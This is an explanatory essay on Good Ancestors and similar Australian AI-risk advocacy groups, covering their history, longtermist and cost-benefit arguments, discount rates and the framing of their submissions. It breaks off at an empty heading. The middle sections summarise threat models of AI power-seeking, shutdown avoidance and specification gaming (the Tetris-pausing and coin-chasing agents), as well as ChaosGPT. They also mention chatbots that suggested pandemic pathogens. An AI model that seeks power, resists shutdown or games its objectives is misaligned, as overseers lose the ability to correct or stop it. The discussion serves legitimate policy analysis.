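# Advocacy on AI Risk for Future Generations: Good Ancestors and Similar Organisations

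## What these organisations are and where they came from

Good Ancestors is an Australian charity that presses governments to prepare for global catastrophic risks, especially those from artificial intelligence (AI). It belongs to a small group of charities and policy institutes in Australia, Britain, Brussels and Geneva whose staff work on AI policy because they care about people in the far future. These organisations write submissions to official inquiries, brief ministers and advisers, and campaign for new laws and government bodies.

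In a fundraising profile from about 2025, Good Ancestors said that about 80% of its effort goes to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The charity's other stated concerns are pandemics and catastrophic disasters. Its attention seems to have been more evenly spread at first. The notes to *Good Ancestors* (2023), a conference talk by its chief executive, Greg Sadler, mention food security and disasters as well as AI and pandemic prevention.

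### The founding of Good Ancestors

The charity came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. *What's Happening in Australia*, a forum post from late 2022, names Nathan Sherburn, who had earlier co-founded a start-up, and Bradley Tjandra, a former actuarial consultant, as co-founders of the Good Ancestors Project. The Project ran a shared office in Sydney and acted as a fiscal sponsor, meaning it employed people and administered grants for groups that had no legal body of their own. Sadler led the separate policy work and wanted to develop Australian policies "derived from effective altruist, longtermist and related principles". His 2023 talk covered the previous twelve months of policy advocacy, so that work probably began in 2022 as well.

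Two legal bodies came out of this. CivicGraph's *Good Ancestors Policy Ltd* (2026), a copy of public register data, lists a registered charity in Parkdale, a suburb of Melbourne, with one full-time post and six volunteers in 2023. This is the advocacy organisation people now call "Good Ancestors". CivicGraph's *The Good Ancestors Project Ltd* (2026) covers the fiscal sponsor, listing other charities as its beneficiaries and giving the Wollemi Foundation's website as its own. The two companies shared directors, but grants that the sponsor passed on to other groups were not income for the policy work.

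A second account traces Good Ancestors to Nathan Ashby's policy work. According to Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Nathan Ashby*, an archive of passages from the blog Astral Codex Ten, the blog's grants programme paid Ashby in 2021 to begin policy work in Australia. By November 2022 he had founded the Institute for Effective Policy with Austen Erickson and Susan Pennings, and they were seeking an amendment to a disaster-fund bill so that the money could also go to longer-term risks. The blog later said that Ashby's work "eventually evolved (it's complicated)" into Good Ancestors, and in 2025 the programme gave Sadler $65,000 to continue. The two accounts can both be true, since the first is about companies and the second is about a line of policy work. How Ashby's institute and Sadler's team came together remains unclear.

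In an undated note on Manifund, a platform where individual donors hand out grants, one grantmaker explained giving Sadler's team the last $5,000 of a budget. The grantmaker thought it reasonably likely that the organisation would close anyway, but reasoned that a little money might go further in Australian policy because most donors in this field are in Britain and the United States. The grantmaker also gave weight to Sadler's own judgement that he would do more good outside the civil service than in it.

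On the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as greg s, Sadler says he spent about 15 years in Australia's national security community, including time in the Prime Minister's Department and as a senior adviser to the Home Affairs Minister. According to the charity's profile, he also worked on the COVID-19 response, cyber security and critical infrastructure, and counter-terrorism. He was still chief executive in January 2026, when he appeared on Per Capita's podcast (*Long Game with Greg Sadler*, 2026). He is also secretary of Effective Altruism Australia and has served on the board or advisory board of ALLFED, which researches how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

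His forum comments partly explain why a public servant would start a lobby group. As an adviser he had been lobbied by large international charities, and he thought they were remarkably good at getting what they wanted. His usual example was Save the Children, which by his rough estimate had fewer people and less money than the effective altruism movement, yet had access to the leaders of dozens of countries. He concluded that effective altruists were wasting their potential influence by splitting into many tiny organisations. The comparison is an insider's impression, and he admits the numbers are hard to know, but it does explain why the organisation he went on to run puts policy advocacy ahead of research.

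As a charity, Good Ancestors may argue for changes in the law, but it cannot have the purpose of promoting or opposing a party or candidate. In Australia, registration as a charity does not make gifts to it tax-deductible, and Good Ancestors Policy's *Donation FAQs* states that gifts to groups working on existential risk or the protection of future generations do not qualify. It suggests that donors reduce their gifts by the amount the deduction would have saved them. The charity hopes the rule will change and has lobbied for that, so it is an interested party on this question.

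Good Ancestors is also connected with Australians for AI Safety, a campaign in which AI researchers and company founders sign demands on government. A note from the charity's team accompanies *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*, which announced the campaign's push before the 2025 federal election. The note shows that Good Ancestors is close to the campaign, but does not prove that the charity runs it. The announcement quotes supporters including Soroush Pour, chief executive of Harmony Intelligence, who asks for a dedicated AI Safety Institute to bring technical expertise into government, and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who argues that middle powers such as Australia can shape the global discussion. Richard Dazeley, a professor of AI at Deakin University, wants both an institute and an AI Act.

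### The phrase "good ancestor"

The name echoes the question "are we being good ancestors?", which people usually credit to Jonas Salk, who developed the first successful polio vaccine. *Are we being good ancestors?* (Kelly, 2007) takes its wording secondhand, from a speech in which the futurist Jamais Cascio recalled Salk. Cascio gave the speech at the Singularity Summit, a conference about machines that might surpass human intelligence, so he was applying Salk's question to AI fifteen years before the Australian charity appeared.

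The public philosopher Roman Krznaric brought the phrase to a wider audience with his book *The Good Ancestor* (2020). Darmody's *A Conversation with Roman Krznaric*, an interview in the Australian magazine *Dumbo Feather*, opens with a visit to the Long Now Foundation, the San Francisco group that promotes long-term thinking and on whose site Kelly had written. Salk's question was well known among Australian advocates by October 2024, when the Valuing Children Initiative used it as the starting point for *Now for the Long Term*, an event on law, health and child advocacy.

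The idea of a duty to descendants is much older than these organisations. In Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) teaching in North America, leaders should consider how a decision will affect the seventh generation to come. In many Aboriginal traditions, people look after Country (the land and everything that lives on it) on behalf of past and future generations. These duties are tied to a particular people and place, whereas the charities in this field mostly speak of everyone who will ever live.

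The Good Ancestors home page has no explanation of the organisation's name, so the reason for choosing it has to be inferred. The statement of purpose there is about problems that could affect many people, "including future generations", and on which government decisions could dramatically shape the future. That fits Salk's question well enough, but the founders may have had Salk, Krznaric or neither in mind.

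### Future generations and kinds of risk

Future generations are people not yet born, though some organisations stretch the term to include today's young people. The Valuing Children Initiative, for instance, put children, young people and "those yet to come" side by side. The difference matters in practice because a ten-year-old can speak to a journalist now and vote in a few years, while a person who will be born in 2150 has to rely entirely on people who claim to speak for her. In *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), its submission to a state parliamentary inquiry, the charity Good Ancestors Policy kept the two groups separate and said it cared about "today's Australians and future generations".

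Intergenerational justice concerns what people alive at one time owe to those who live at another. Public debt is the standard example. A government that borrows to pay for this year's spending leaves the bill to later taxpayers, who had no say in it. If the loan paid for a railway that still runs in sixty years, those taxpayers also inherit something useful, so they have less reason to object. People who debate such cases disagree about how to share costs and benefits between generations, but they assume that the later generations will exist.

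A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. One example is a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19, which could kill hundreds of millions of people and wreck economies for decades but still leave enough people and knowledge to rebuild.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A collapse that left survivors would also qualify if civilisation never recovered. Every existential risk is therefore a global catastrophic risk, but most global catastrophes people can imagine would not be existential. Whether a pandemic would be existential depends on how many people it killed and whether the survivors could recover.

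Longtermism is the moral view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, which goes further than intergenerational justice. Longtermists can count each person equally and rely on how many future people there may be. People often misstate this. For example, the description of Acast's podcast *Should We Care About Existential Risk?*, with the Australian MP Andrew Leigh and the philosopher Peter Singer, includes the question of whether unborn generations should count for more than people alive today. People can also fear extinction without being longtermists, because it would kill everyone now alive too.

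Good Ancestors has used several of these terms for itself. Sadler's entry in the 2022 forum post referred to longtermist principles, the 2023 submission to "reducing existential risk", and the profile from about 2025 to safeguarding Australia against global catastrophic risks. Readers can agree with the later wording without holding any view about the distant future. The change in wording does not establish that the charity's beliefs changed, because the three texts had different audiences and its home page still invites people who want to prevent existential risks to get in touch.

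### Why AI came to head the list

Effective altruists compare causes by asking how large a problem is, how many people already work on it and how much extra effort would help. In the movement's early years, this led many of them to malaria nets and other cheap ways to save lives in poor countries. When they also count future people, the same questions lead towards problems that could end or permanently damage the human future, especially those few others are working on. The late-2022 forum post shows that the Australian community had both sets of concerns. It lists groups working against lead paint and for farmed animals alongside two organisations that supported would-be AI safety researchers.

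*The Precipice* (2020) did more than any other book to rank the risks. Its author, Toby Ord, was an Australian philosopher at Oxford and a founder of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. Ord argues that humanity entered an unusually dangerous period in the middle of the twentieth century, when it acquired the means to destroy itself. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. Advanced AI that does not share human values accounted for the largest part, at one in ten, compared with one in thirty for engineered pandemics and about one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change. These figures are Ord's own careful judgements, and there is no record of past extinctions by technology to check them against. But anyone who accepts even their rough order has a reason to work on AI first,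 and many of Ord's readers did.

The worry about AI takes two main forms. The first is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. Good Ancestors Policy, which called this "dual-use" in its 2023 submission, cited an experiment in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested four pathogens that could cause a pandemic, explained how to make them from synthetic DNA and named suppliers unlikely to screen orders. The experiment is good evidence that the safeguards of the time could fail, but much weaker evidence that the students could have made any of the pathogens, because it did not test laboratory skill.

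Loss of control means that an AI system pursues harmful goals nobody intended and people cannot correct or stop it. Good Ancestors Policy wrote of "rogue AI", an autonomous system that pursues dangerous goals and may no longer be under human direction. Its example was ChaosGPT, which an anonymous user built in 2023 on a freely available AI agent. The program searched for information about nuclear weapons and posted hateful messages on Twitter, but did nothing more. It is an awkward example because the user set out to create something destructive, which is closer to misuse. The charity used it mainly to point out that no law or agency had prevented it, and that the program failed only because it wasn't capable enough.

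Governments can reduce misuse of AI partly through measures outside the AI industry, such as requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders. Preventing loss of control depends far more on knowing what AI systems can do and how they behave, and few ministries have people who can find that out.

### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems, studies their risks and advises ministers and regulators. Britain set up the first in November 2023 from an expert taskforce it had formed earlier that year. In October 2023, Good Ancestors Policy asked New South Wales to help create a national laboratory for AI safety, with the taskforce as one of its models.

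Australia now has such a body, the AI Safety Institute, within its Department of Industry, Science and Resources. According to its *About us* page, the institute has its own technical specialists and draws on CSIRO, the national science agency, and the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cyber security. Its staff follow frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and monitor harms from AI already in use. They take part in joint tests with counterparts abroad. These tests have covered how models perform in different languages and whether AI agents, systems that act on their own towards a goal, leak data or assist fraud. The institute also has agreements to work with leading AI companies on safety.

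A regulator, by contrast, enforces rules. It can typically investigate a company, order it to stop a practice and seek a penalty. Australia's AI Safety Institute lists no such powers among its functions. If its testers found that a popular AI agent gave away customers' personal details, they could measure how often this happened, warn ministers and take the results to the privacy regulator. Any requirement for the company to change would then depend on that regulator and existing privacy law, because Australia relies mainly on general laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and online safety, to deal with harm from AI. If a danger falls outside all of those laws, the institute can describe it and recommend a response, but only Parliament can create a legal duty to address it.

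## Why concern for future people leads to AI policy

Someone who cares about future generations could spend a career on soil, public debt or the climate. Getting from that concern to AI policy takes an argument with several steps, and people who reject the conclusion usually object to one step in particular. As a list of premises, the argument runs:

1. Future people matter morally, whoever they turn out to be.
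2. There may be very many of them.
3. AI could cause a catastrophe that nobody ever undoes.
4. Governments can make that catastrophe less likely by acting now.
5. Elected governments give it too little weight, because future people have no vote.

Anyone who accepts all five has a reason to press governments about AI. The strength of that reason depends on how many people are at stake, how likely the catastrophe is and how much a government can do about it.

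### Future people and their number

Few people deny that future people matter to some degree. Burying leaking drums of poison is wrong even if the first child they injure won't be born for sixty years. People disagree about whether it is a loss if future people never exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction would then be terrible for the people it killed, but the generations never born would add nothing to the loss, because a person who is never born misses nothing. The philosopher Jan Narveson defended a view of this kind in 1973.

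The usual reply is that large policies change who is born. An energy policy affects where people live and whom they meet, and after a few generations nobody alive would have existed under the alternative. Even if the policy left those people poor and sick, it would have made none of them worse off. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and most philosophers think a theory is mistaken if it gives no grounds for objecting to such a policy. But one can accept the reply and still doubt that extra happy people make the world better. Johann Frick doubts it, but he thinks we have a reason to preserve humanity because humanity itself is valuable. On his view, extinction would still be a grave loss, though it can't be measured by counting possible lives.

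Longtermists who count future people get enormous numbers. In 2013, Nick Bostrom assumed a billion people at a time for a billion years, which comes to about 10 million billion lives of a century each. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million would then be worth 100 million lives. Many people distrust this kind of reasoning, because by the same logic they should hand their savings to a stranger who promised a large enough reward. Longtermists answer that the danger from AI is far greater than one in a hundred million, and cite estimates such as Ord's one in ten. But that doesn't establish how much anyone's work reduces the danger, and there is no record from which to estimate how far one charity's submission shifts the chance of extinction. A submission could even raise it, since a rule that slowed careful companies could leave careless ones in the lead.

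David Thorstad, a philosopher and persistent critic of longtermism, raised a different difficulty in a 2023 paper, *High Risk, Low Reward*. Suppose the chance of extinction is *r* in every century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect 1/*r* centuries in all, counting this one. A policy that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*. Multiplying the two cancels *r*, so the policy is worth *f* centuries of human life. If *r* is one in six and *f* is one tenth, the gain is a tenth of a century, which is valuable but far from astronomical. To get an astronomical value, a longtermist has to hold that the risk is high now and will later fall close to zero and stay there. Ord does think something like this, but it needs a separate argument.

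### Whether AI could cause a permanent catastrophe

*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) distinguishes four ways AI could affect people a century or more from now. AI could change the chance of a global catastrophe or the chance of extinction. It could help lock some feature of the world in place, as when a totalitarian government uses AI to make itself almost impossible to remove. It could also bring another lasting change, possibly a good one, such as the end of all disease. Lock-in should worry even people who care only about those who will actually exist, because real people would live under such a government and have bad lives.

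Loss of control gets more attention from philosophers. In a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith made an argument with six steps: (1) by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act powerfully; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to give them the right aims than to make them attractive enough to use; (4) some systems with the wrong aims will seek power over people; (5) their power will grow until humanity has none; and (6) this will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith allowed for doubt at each step and still put the overall chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 above 10%.

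Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the middle of this argument, which relies on instrumental convergence. This is the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals will all tend to seek it. Thorstad accepts that power is useful, but points out that he wouldn't rob a bank even though money would help him with many of his goals, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Carlsmith's conclusion requires AI systems that care so little about anything else that they would disempower all of humanity to achieve their goals.

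People who fear loss of control point to systems that learned the wrong thing in training. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, mention a program that paused Tetris for ever to avoid losing. Another had learned to win a game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the program still headed right. Thorstad replies that these were simple systems and that language models have a much better grasp of what people want. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

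That is weak evidence, because a written answer to a hypothetical question shows little about how a model would act over a long task with real tools. Thorstad himself notes that a system aiming to disempower people would be unlikely to say so.

Thorstad has a stronger objection to the mathematical version of the argument. Alexander Turner and colleagues modelled an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. They showed that, across the different ways of swapping the rewards among the states, the agent's best plan tends to keep more options open. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state for ever, so most arrangements of the rewards favour avoiding the switch. Thorstad replies that these arrangements need not be likely just because they are the majority. A man who enjoys helping an old lady across the road and would hate to rob her could in principle have had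 the opposite values, but nobody chose his values at random. Developers do not choose a model's values at random either, so the theorem cannot be used to predict the goals of trained systems.

These objections leave the probability of loss of control uncertain, but they do not show that it is low. They also do not address misuse or lock-in by human rulers. Thorstad advises that public concern should be proportionate to the strength of the argument, and that doubts about AI risk make poverty, global health and climate change relatively better causes. An advocate can reply that governments routinely prepare for dangers they think improbable. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, which Shulman and Thornley cite, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI causes extinction or something about as bad. They warn, however, that answers to a similar earlier survey shifted implausibly with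 small changes in the wording. The 5% figure is probably better read as a sign that many specialists do not dismiss the danger than as a measurement of it.

### Whether governments can help by acting now

Clarke and Whittlestone describe the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to steer, but nobody yet knows what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, changing it is slow and expensive. Governments also know less about new technologies than the companies that build them, cannot match those companies' salaries, and face lobbying from firms that oppose change. A law written for today's AI may therefore address the wrong problems, and a later government can repeal it.

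Protections can lapse easily, as some of the policies that advocates recommend show. Shulman and Thornley relay proposals to reduce nuclear risk by restarting the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and re-establishing the agreed limits on Iran's nuclear activity. Both agreements were hard-won but later collapsed.

However, an early policy can have permanent effects even if it is later repealed. If a testing requirement catches one dangerous system in 2029, later generations still benefit after the requirement is repealed in 2035. A sound measure need only be in force when the danger comes. That favours building expertise inside government, which remains useful when the technology changes, over writing detailed rules about particular models. The timing is still a guess, and measures that come too early can lose their funding or staff before anyone needs them.

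The claim that governments neglect future people because they cannot vote is the most familiar of the five and perhaps the least secure. Politicians face elections every few years, and people born in 2150 cannot vote them out. But Shulman and Thornley argue that the American government spends far too little on preventing catastrophes even if only living Americans count. They put spending on catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year. If they are right, governments are also failing people who can vote, so future people's lack of votes cannot be the whole explanation. Shulman and Thornley suggest that people also find it hard to picture an unprecedented disaster, and that anyone who works to prevent one bears much of the burden but gets a tiny share of the benefit.

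### What a harm in 100 years counts for today

Australian officials who propose a major regulation have to compare its costs and benefits in money. They discount future amounts, counting them for less the further off they are. At a yearly rate *r*, a harm of *B* dollars in *t* years counts today as *B* / (1 + *r*)^*t*. The Office of Impact Analysis (2023), which checks these comparisons for the federal government, requires a central rate of 7% after inflation, with tests at 3% and 10%. The 7% requirement still stood when the Australian Treasury (2025) described it. New South Wales has cut its central rate from 7% to 5%, according to *New developments in NSW CBA guidelines*. A harm a century away counts for about 6.6 times as much at 5% as at 7%.

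| Discount rate | What A$1 million of harm in 100 years counts for today |
|---|---|
| 3% | about A$52,000 |
| 5% | about A$7,600 |
| 7% | about A$1,150 |
| 10% | about A$73 |

There is a good reason to discount future financial harms. A$1,150 invested at 7% grows to about A$1 million in a century, so a government that spends more than A$1,150 today to prevent A$1 million of harm in 100 years could do better by investing the money and paying compensation. This reasoning works less well for deaths, because nobody can compensate the dead and governments rarely set up the fund. If officials discounted lives at 7%, one death today would count for as much as 868 deaths 100 years from now, and the deaths of eight billion people about 340 years from now would count for less than one death today.

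The Office of Impact Analysis rejects using a lower discount rate for effects on later generations. It says there is no accepted way to value one generation's welfare against another's, and suggests that officials discuss future generations in written commentary alongside the calculation. It also advises caution about assessing effects more than 20 years ahead. In practice, officials are likely to mention people born after about 2050 in the commentary but leave them out of the calculation.

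Other governments are arguing about this too. When HM Treasury reviewed Britain's rules in 2025, several of those consulted said the discount rate unfairly undermined schemes with distant benefits. The independent review that followed, HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, reports "strong and often conflicting opinions" on the subject.

Discounting does far less to a catastrophe that might happen soon. Even at 7%, a harm ten years away keeps about half its value.

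### An argument that needs only people now alive

Shulman and Thornley, who are sympathetic to longtermism, think governments should not base policy on it. If the loss of future generations outweighs almost everything else, a government should demand extreme sacrifices now for minute reductions in the risk of that loss. It might build underground colonies whose residents never leave, and pay for them by cutting pensions and medical care. Voters would remove such a government from office. Shulman and Thornley therefore base their case for reducing the risk on the interests of people alive today, using the cost-benefit tests that American agencies already apply to roads and pollution.

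Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics can be combined with his 5% for a full-scale nuclear war, whether or not humanity would recover from it. This gives about a 17% chance of at least one such disaster over the next hundred years, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The calculation counts only disasters that kill at least five billion people, out of a world population below nine billion. An average American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

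Next they propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it lowers the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. Agencies value each life based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At $7 million each, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting for a full ten years at 7% leaves $646 billion. About four-fifths of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the package passes the test even if benefits to future people are not counted. The benefits are over 20 times the costs under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic.

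The argument depends on the estimate that the measures would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. They defend this estimate by asking the reader to imagine a great many worlds like ours, and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That judgement has little room for error on their cautious figures, because the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.08 of a percentage point when only living Americans are counted.

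Most of the total would go to protection against pandemics, and at most $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. The pandemic measures can be justified by the damage from diseases like COVID-19, which occur about once a century. AI has no comparable record, so the case for spending on it depends much more on estimates like Ord's.

Shulman and Thornley expect this approach to deliver nearly as much safety as a longtermist policy would, because the best measures for protecting the distant future mostly protect the living too. The main exceptions are measures such as refuges, where a few survivors could rebuild after a disaster that killed nearly everyone else. They would let governments spend what citizens are willing to give for moral reasons on these measures. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually.

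Some longtermists object to relying on cost-benefit tests because these tests don't inspire voters and politicians, who may be moved more by concern for our descendants. This objection is about persuasion, and a minister could approve a policy because it passes the test but still explain it to voters by talking about their grandchildren.

### The same sum for Australia

The official Australian figure for a life appears in the Office of Impact Analysis' *Value of statistical life* (2026), which gives A$5.87 million, or A$5.9 million rounded. The population was 27.8 million in December 2025, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australia's population up 1.5% in December 2025* (2026). Suppose that a policy lowers the chance of everyone's death by one in a million. On average it saves 27.8 Australian lives:

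27.8 million × 1/1,000,000 × A$5.87 million ≈ A$163 million

This is A$5.87 per resident. If the benefit came only after ten years, discounting at 7% would reduce the total to about A$83 million.

Economists dispute the value of a life. In *Pricing Lives*, Viscusi scaled American evidence from wages in dangerous jobs to Australian incomes and arrived at A$10.0 million, more than double the official figure at the time. That would raise the A$163 million to A$278 million. Accounting for age would lower the total, because the official figure is for a young adult with at least 40 years to live, and a catastrophe would kill old people too. At the official A$253,000 for a year of life, someone with nine years left counts for about A$2 million. It is also doubtful whether figures drawn from ordinary accidents apply to the death of a whole society. People might pay more to prevent that, or they might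 be unable to give a meaningful answer about how much they would pay.

All of this changes the result by a factor of two or three, but the estimate of the risk can change it a thousandfold. An institute that costs A$20 million a year would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of everyone's death that year by about one in eight million. Ord's estimate of one in ten for the century is roughly one in a thousand per year. If every such catastrophe killed everyone, the institute would need to remove only about one part in 8,600 of that risk, which almost any competent body might manage. If Ord's figure is a thousand times too high, the institute would have to remove about 12% of the worldwide risk from AI, which is hardly believable for a small agency in a country where few of the leading models are built.

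The official method leaves out some things that matter here. It normally counts only people living in Australia, although a safer technology protects everyone. Australia could also leave the work to richer countries and benefit without contributing, but if every country reasoned like that, none would do enough. Shulman and Thornley propose that countries share the costs of measures too expensive for any one of them. However, rules that slow AI down may delay cures and other benefits, and those delays also lead to deaths.

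Argument alone can therefore show that reducing the risk would be worth paying for, and roughly how much, but not that a particular institute or law would reduce it. Someone who accepts every premise could still think that Australia should fund technical research instead of passing an AI Act, or focus on diplomacy. Choosing between these options requires evidence about test results, how companies respond to them and which policies other governments copy.

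### Who may speak for people not yet born

Anyone who claims to represent people not yet born is either self-appointed or appointed by someone else alive today. *Institutions for Future Generations* (2016), a collection edited by Iñigo González-Ricoy and Axel Gosseries, examines ways to represent future people in politics. Tyler John and William MacAskill have proposed four: research bodies inside government, compulsory assessments of how new laws would affect future people, citizens' assemblies that consider their interests, and a legislative chamber devoted to future generations. Wales and a few other places already have a commissioner for future generations.

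Critics object that these representatives lack a mandate. Unborn people cannot authorise or remove them, as voters can with a member of parliament. The representatives can therefore present their own preferences as those of future people, and nobody affected can correct them. This is a real danger in AI policy, because two honest people could speak for those living in 2150 and disagree. One might ask for strict controls to prevent a catastrophe, and the other for rapid development because each year's delay in curing a disease is a loss to everyone born afterwards.

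Defenders reply that we already let people speak for those who cannot speak for themselves, such as infants and patients in a coma. A guardian needs to know only a few of the person's basic interests, not their views on everything. We can safely assume that people in 2150 will not want to live under a tyranny no one can remove, or to die in an engineered pandemic. This supports caution about the worst outcomes, but it doesn't help decide how strict the rules for a hospital chatbot should be.

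The missing mandate also matters more when the representatives have more power. A chamber that could block laws would override voters on behalf of people who never chose it, and choosing its members by lot, as John and MacAskill suggest, would only partly answer this objection. A charity like Good Ancestors can only make its case to elected politicians, who are free to ignore it, so it needs no more of a mandate than any other group that writes submissions. But groups without formal power can still have unequal influence, as Sadler saw when large charities lobbied him.

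Shulman and Thornley propose that longtermists commit, in private as well as in public, to asking governments only for what passes a cost-benefit test or what citizens will willingly fund. They propose this partly out of respect for other people's preferences. They also think people alive today have reason to fear that longtermists with power would impose heavy burdens on them, and that the commitment would make cooperation easier. Outsiders can partly check whether a charity keeps the commitment by comparing what it asks for with what the test allows, but they cannot see what its staff would ask for if they had more power.

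## How they describe AI risk in their own documents

Outsiders can read what Good Ancestors has written for officials, journalists and donors since 2023. Its descriptions of itself and of the danger from AI changed considerably in that time.

### How the charity introduces itself

In October 2023, Good Ancestors Policy told the New South Wales inquiry that it was "dedicated to reducing existential risk and improving the long-term future of humanity". *Horizon 2* (2025), its submission to the Department of Home Affairs on the national cyber security strategy, still mentions the long-term future of humanity when describing the charity, but no longer mentions existential risk or future generations. *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026), its April submission to Home Affairs on critical infrastructure law, opens by describing the charity as providing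 "evidence-based policy recommendations for Australia's biggest challenges", with no reference to the future.

Very little of the charity's 2026 description was new. It kept the method given in the 2025 sentence, making practical recommendations based on evidence, but dropped the aim of improving the long-term future. This may have been partly to save space, since the 2026 submission is three pages long and *Horizon 2* is more than twenty.

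In texts for other readers, Good Ancestors' language did not move steadily away from existential risk. Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, a press release from August 2024, describes Good Ancestors as a charity with policies for "this century's most challenging problems". About a month later, Effective Altruism Sydney's *Help Shape Australia's AI Laws* advertised a workshop with Sadler on mandatory guardrails, the government's proposed legal duties for those who develop or deploy high-risk AI. The notice uses the full 2023 wording. The organisers may have copied an old description, but Sadler was their guest and the charity was their event partner. In its 2025 fundraising profile, Good Ancestors used a phrase of intermediate strength, "global catastrophic risks".

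| Date | Written for | Purpose or work of Good Ancestors |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | New South Wales inquiry | "reducing existential risk and improving the long-term future of humanity" |
| August 2024 | Journalists | "this century's most challenging problems" |
| About September 2024 | Effective altruists in Sydney | Same wording as October 2023 |
| 2025 | Donors | "safeguard against global catastrophic risks" |
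| August 2025 | Home Affairs, on cyber security | "improving the long-term future of humanity" |
| April 2026 | Home Affairs, on critical infrastructure | "evidence-based policy recommendations for Australia's biggest challenges" |

### The open letters of 2023 and 2024

A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first. Someone can argue for the same AI safety institute by putting extinction, economic growth or relations with allies first.

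In July 2023 the campaign Australians for AI Safety put existential risk first in a letter to Ed Husic, the minister then preparing to regulate AI. Good Ancestors says it helps to organise the campaign, and Sadler was the campaign's spokesperson, so the campaign's letters are a fair guide to the charity's public arguments. *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023), a forum post from the day the letter was launched, lists its four requests. The letter asked Husic to recognise catastrophic and existential risks, address them alongside better-known risks despite the uncertainty, work with other countries, and support safety research.

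In its press release for the letter, *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, Australians for AI Safety accuses Husic of dismissing such risks as "darkly negative". Sadler replied that the signatories weren't being alarmist. The release quotes UN secretary-general António Guterres as saying that scientists and experts were calling AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war. Sadler argued that if a body as cautious as the United Nations could acknowledge the danger, the Australian government was falling behind.

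This was an appeal to authority, and the release also contains an appeal to caution. Jenna Ong, a community organiser in Canberra, said that she didn't know whether AI was an existential risk but that common-sense precautions were worth taking "just in case". Her argument is strong for precautions that are easy to take, but much weaker for rules that would hold back useful technology. Several people in the release ask for a longer-term view, but nobody mentions future generations.

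Good Ancestors Policy's October 2023 submission has the most explicit statement of the charity's long-term aims, but most of it covers harms that were already happening or looked close. It begins with faked election material and engineered pathogens, moves on to "undress AIs", which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a nude image, and a chatbot that had persuaded a man to end his life, and ends with rogue AI. The charity also argued that smaller harms were worth dealing with early because a process for restricting undressing apps could provide a roadmap for more serious risks.

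Part of the submission disputed federal officials' views on how soon the largest AI risks could arrive. Australia's Chief Scientist had put these risks at least two to five years away and left them out of a report because they were hard to forecast. At a public meeting, a government adviser compared thinking about them to the Wright brothers working out how to regulate a colony on Mars. The charity answered that this comparison implied a wait of about 150 years, which was out of line with expert opinion. To show how worried experts were, it reported that 48% of those surveyed in 2022 gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The charity chose the more alarming of two accurate summaries of that survey. Shulman and Thornley cite the other, a median estimate of 5%.

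By August 2024 the campaign had a different opening argument. More than 40 Australian AI experts made a joint submission to a Senate inquiry, which the campaign also published as an open letter. "Too often, lessons are learned only after something goes wrong," they wrote, and Australia could not risk that with systems that might match or surpass human abilities. Governments have made flying safer largely by investigating crashes and changing the rules, but that method works only if people survive to learn from a disaster and have time to act before the next one. The experts therefore explained why an existential risk calls for a different approach, though the extracts in the press release don't use the term "existential risk".

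They had also begun to make economic arguments. According to Australians for AI Safety, the experts linked global action on safety to the "economic and social benefits that AI promises", and Sadler said the government would not achieve its economic ambitions unless it satisfied Australians that it was making AI safe. Soroush Pour of Harmony Intelligence told senators that an institute would help create an export industry, and that the outcomes could be catastrophic if the government failed to deal with the risks. *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* (2024), Good Ancestors' summary of its own submission to the same inquiry, still gives misuse and loss of control as the main ways AI could become dangerous.

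### Growth, alliances and infrastructure

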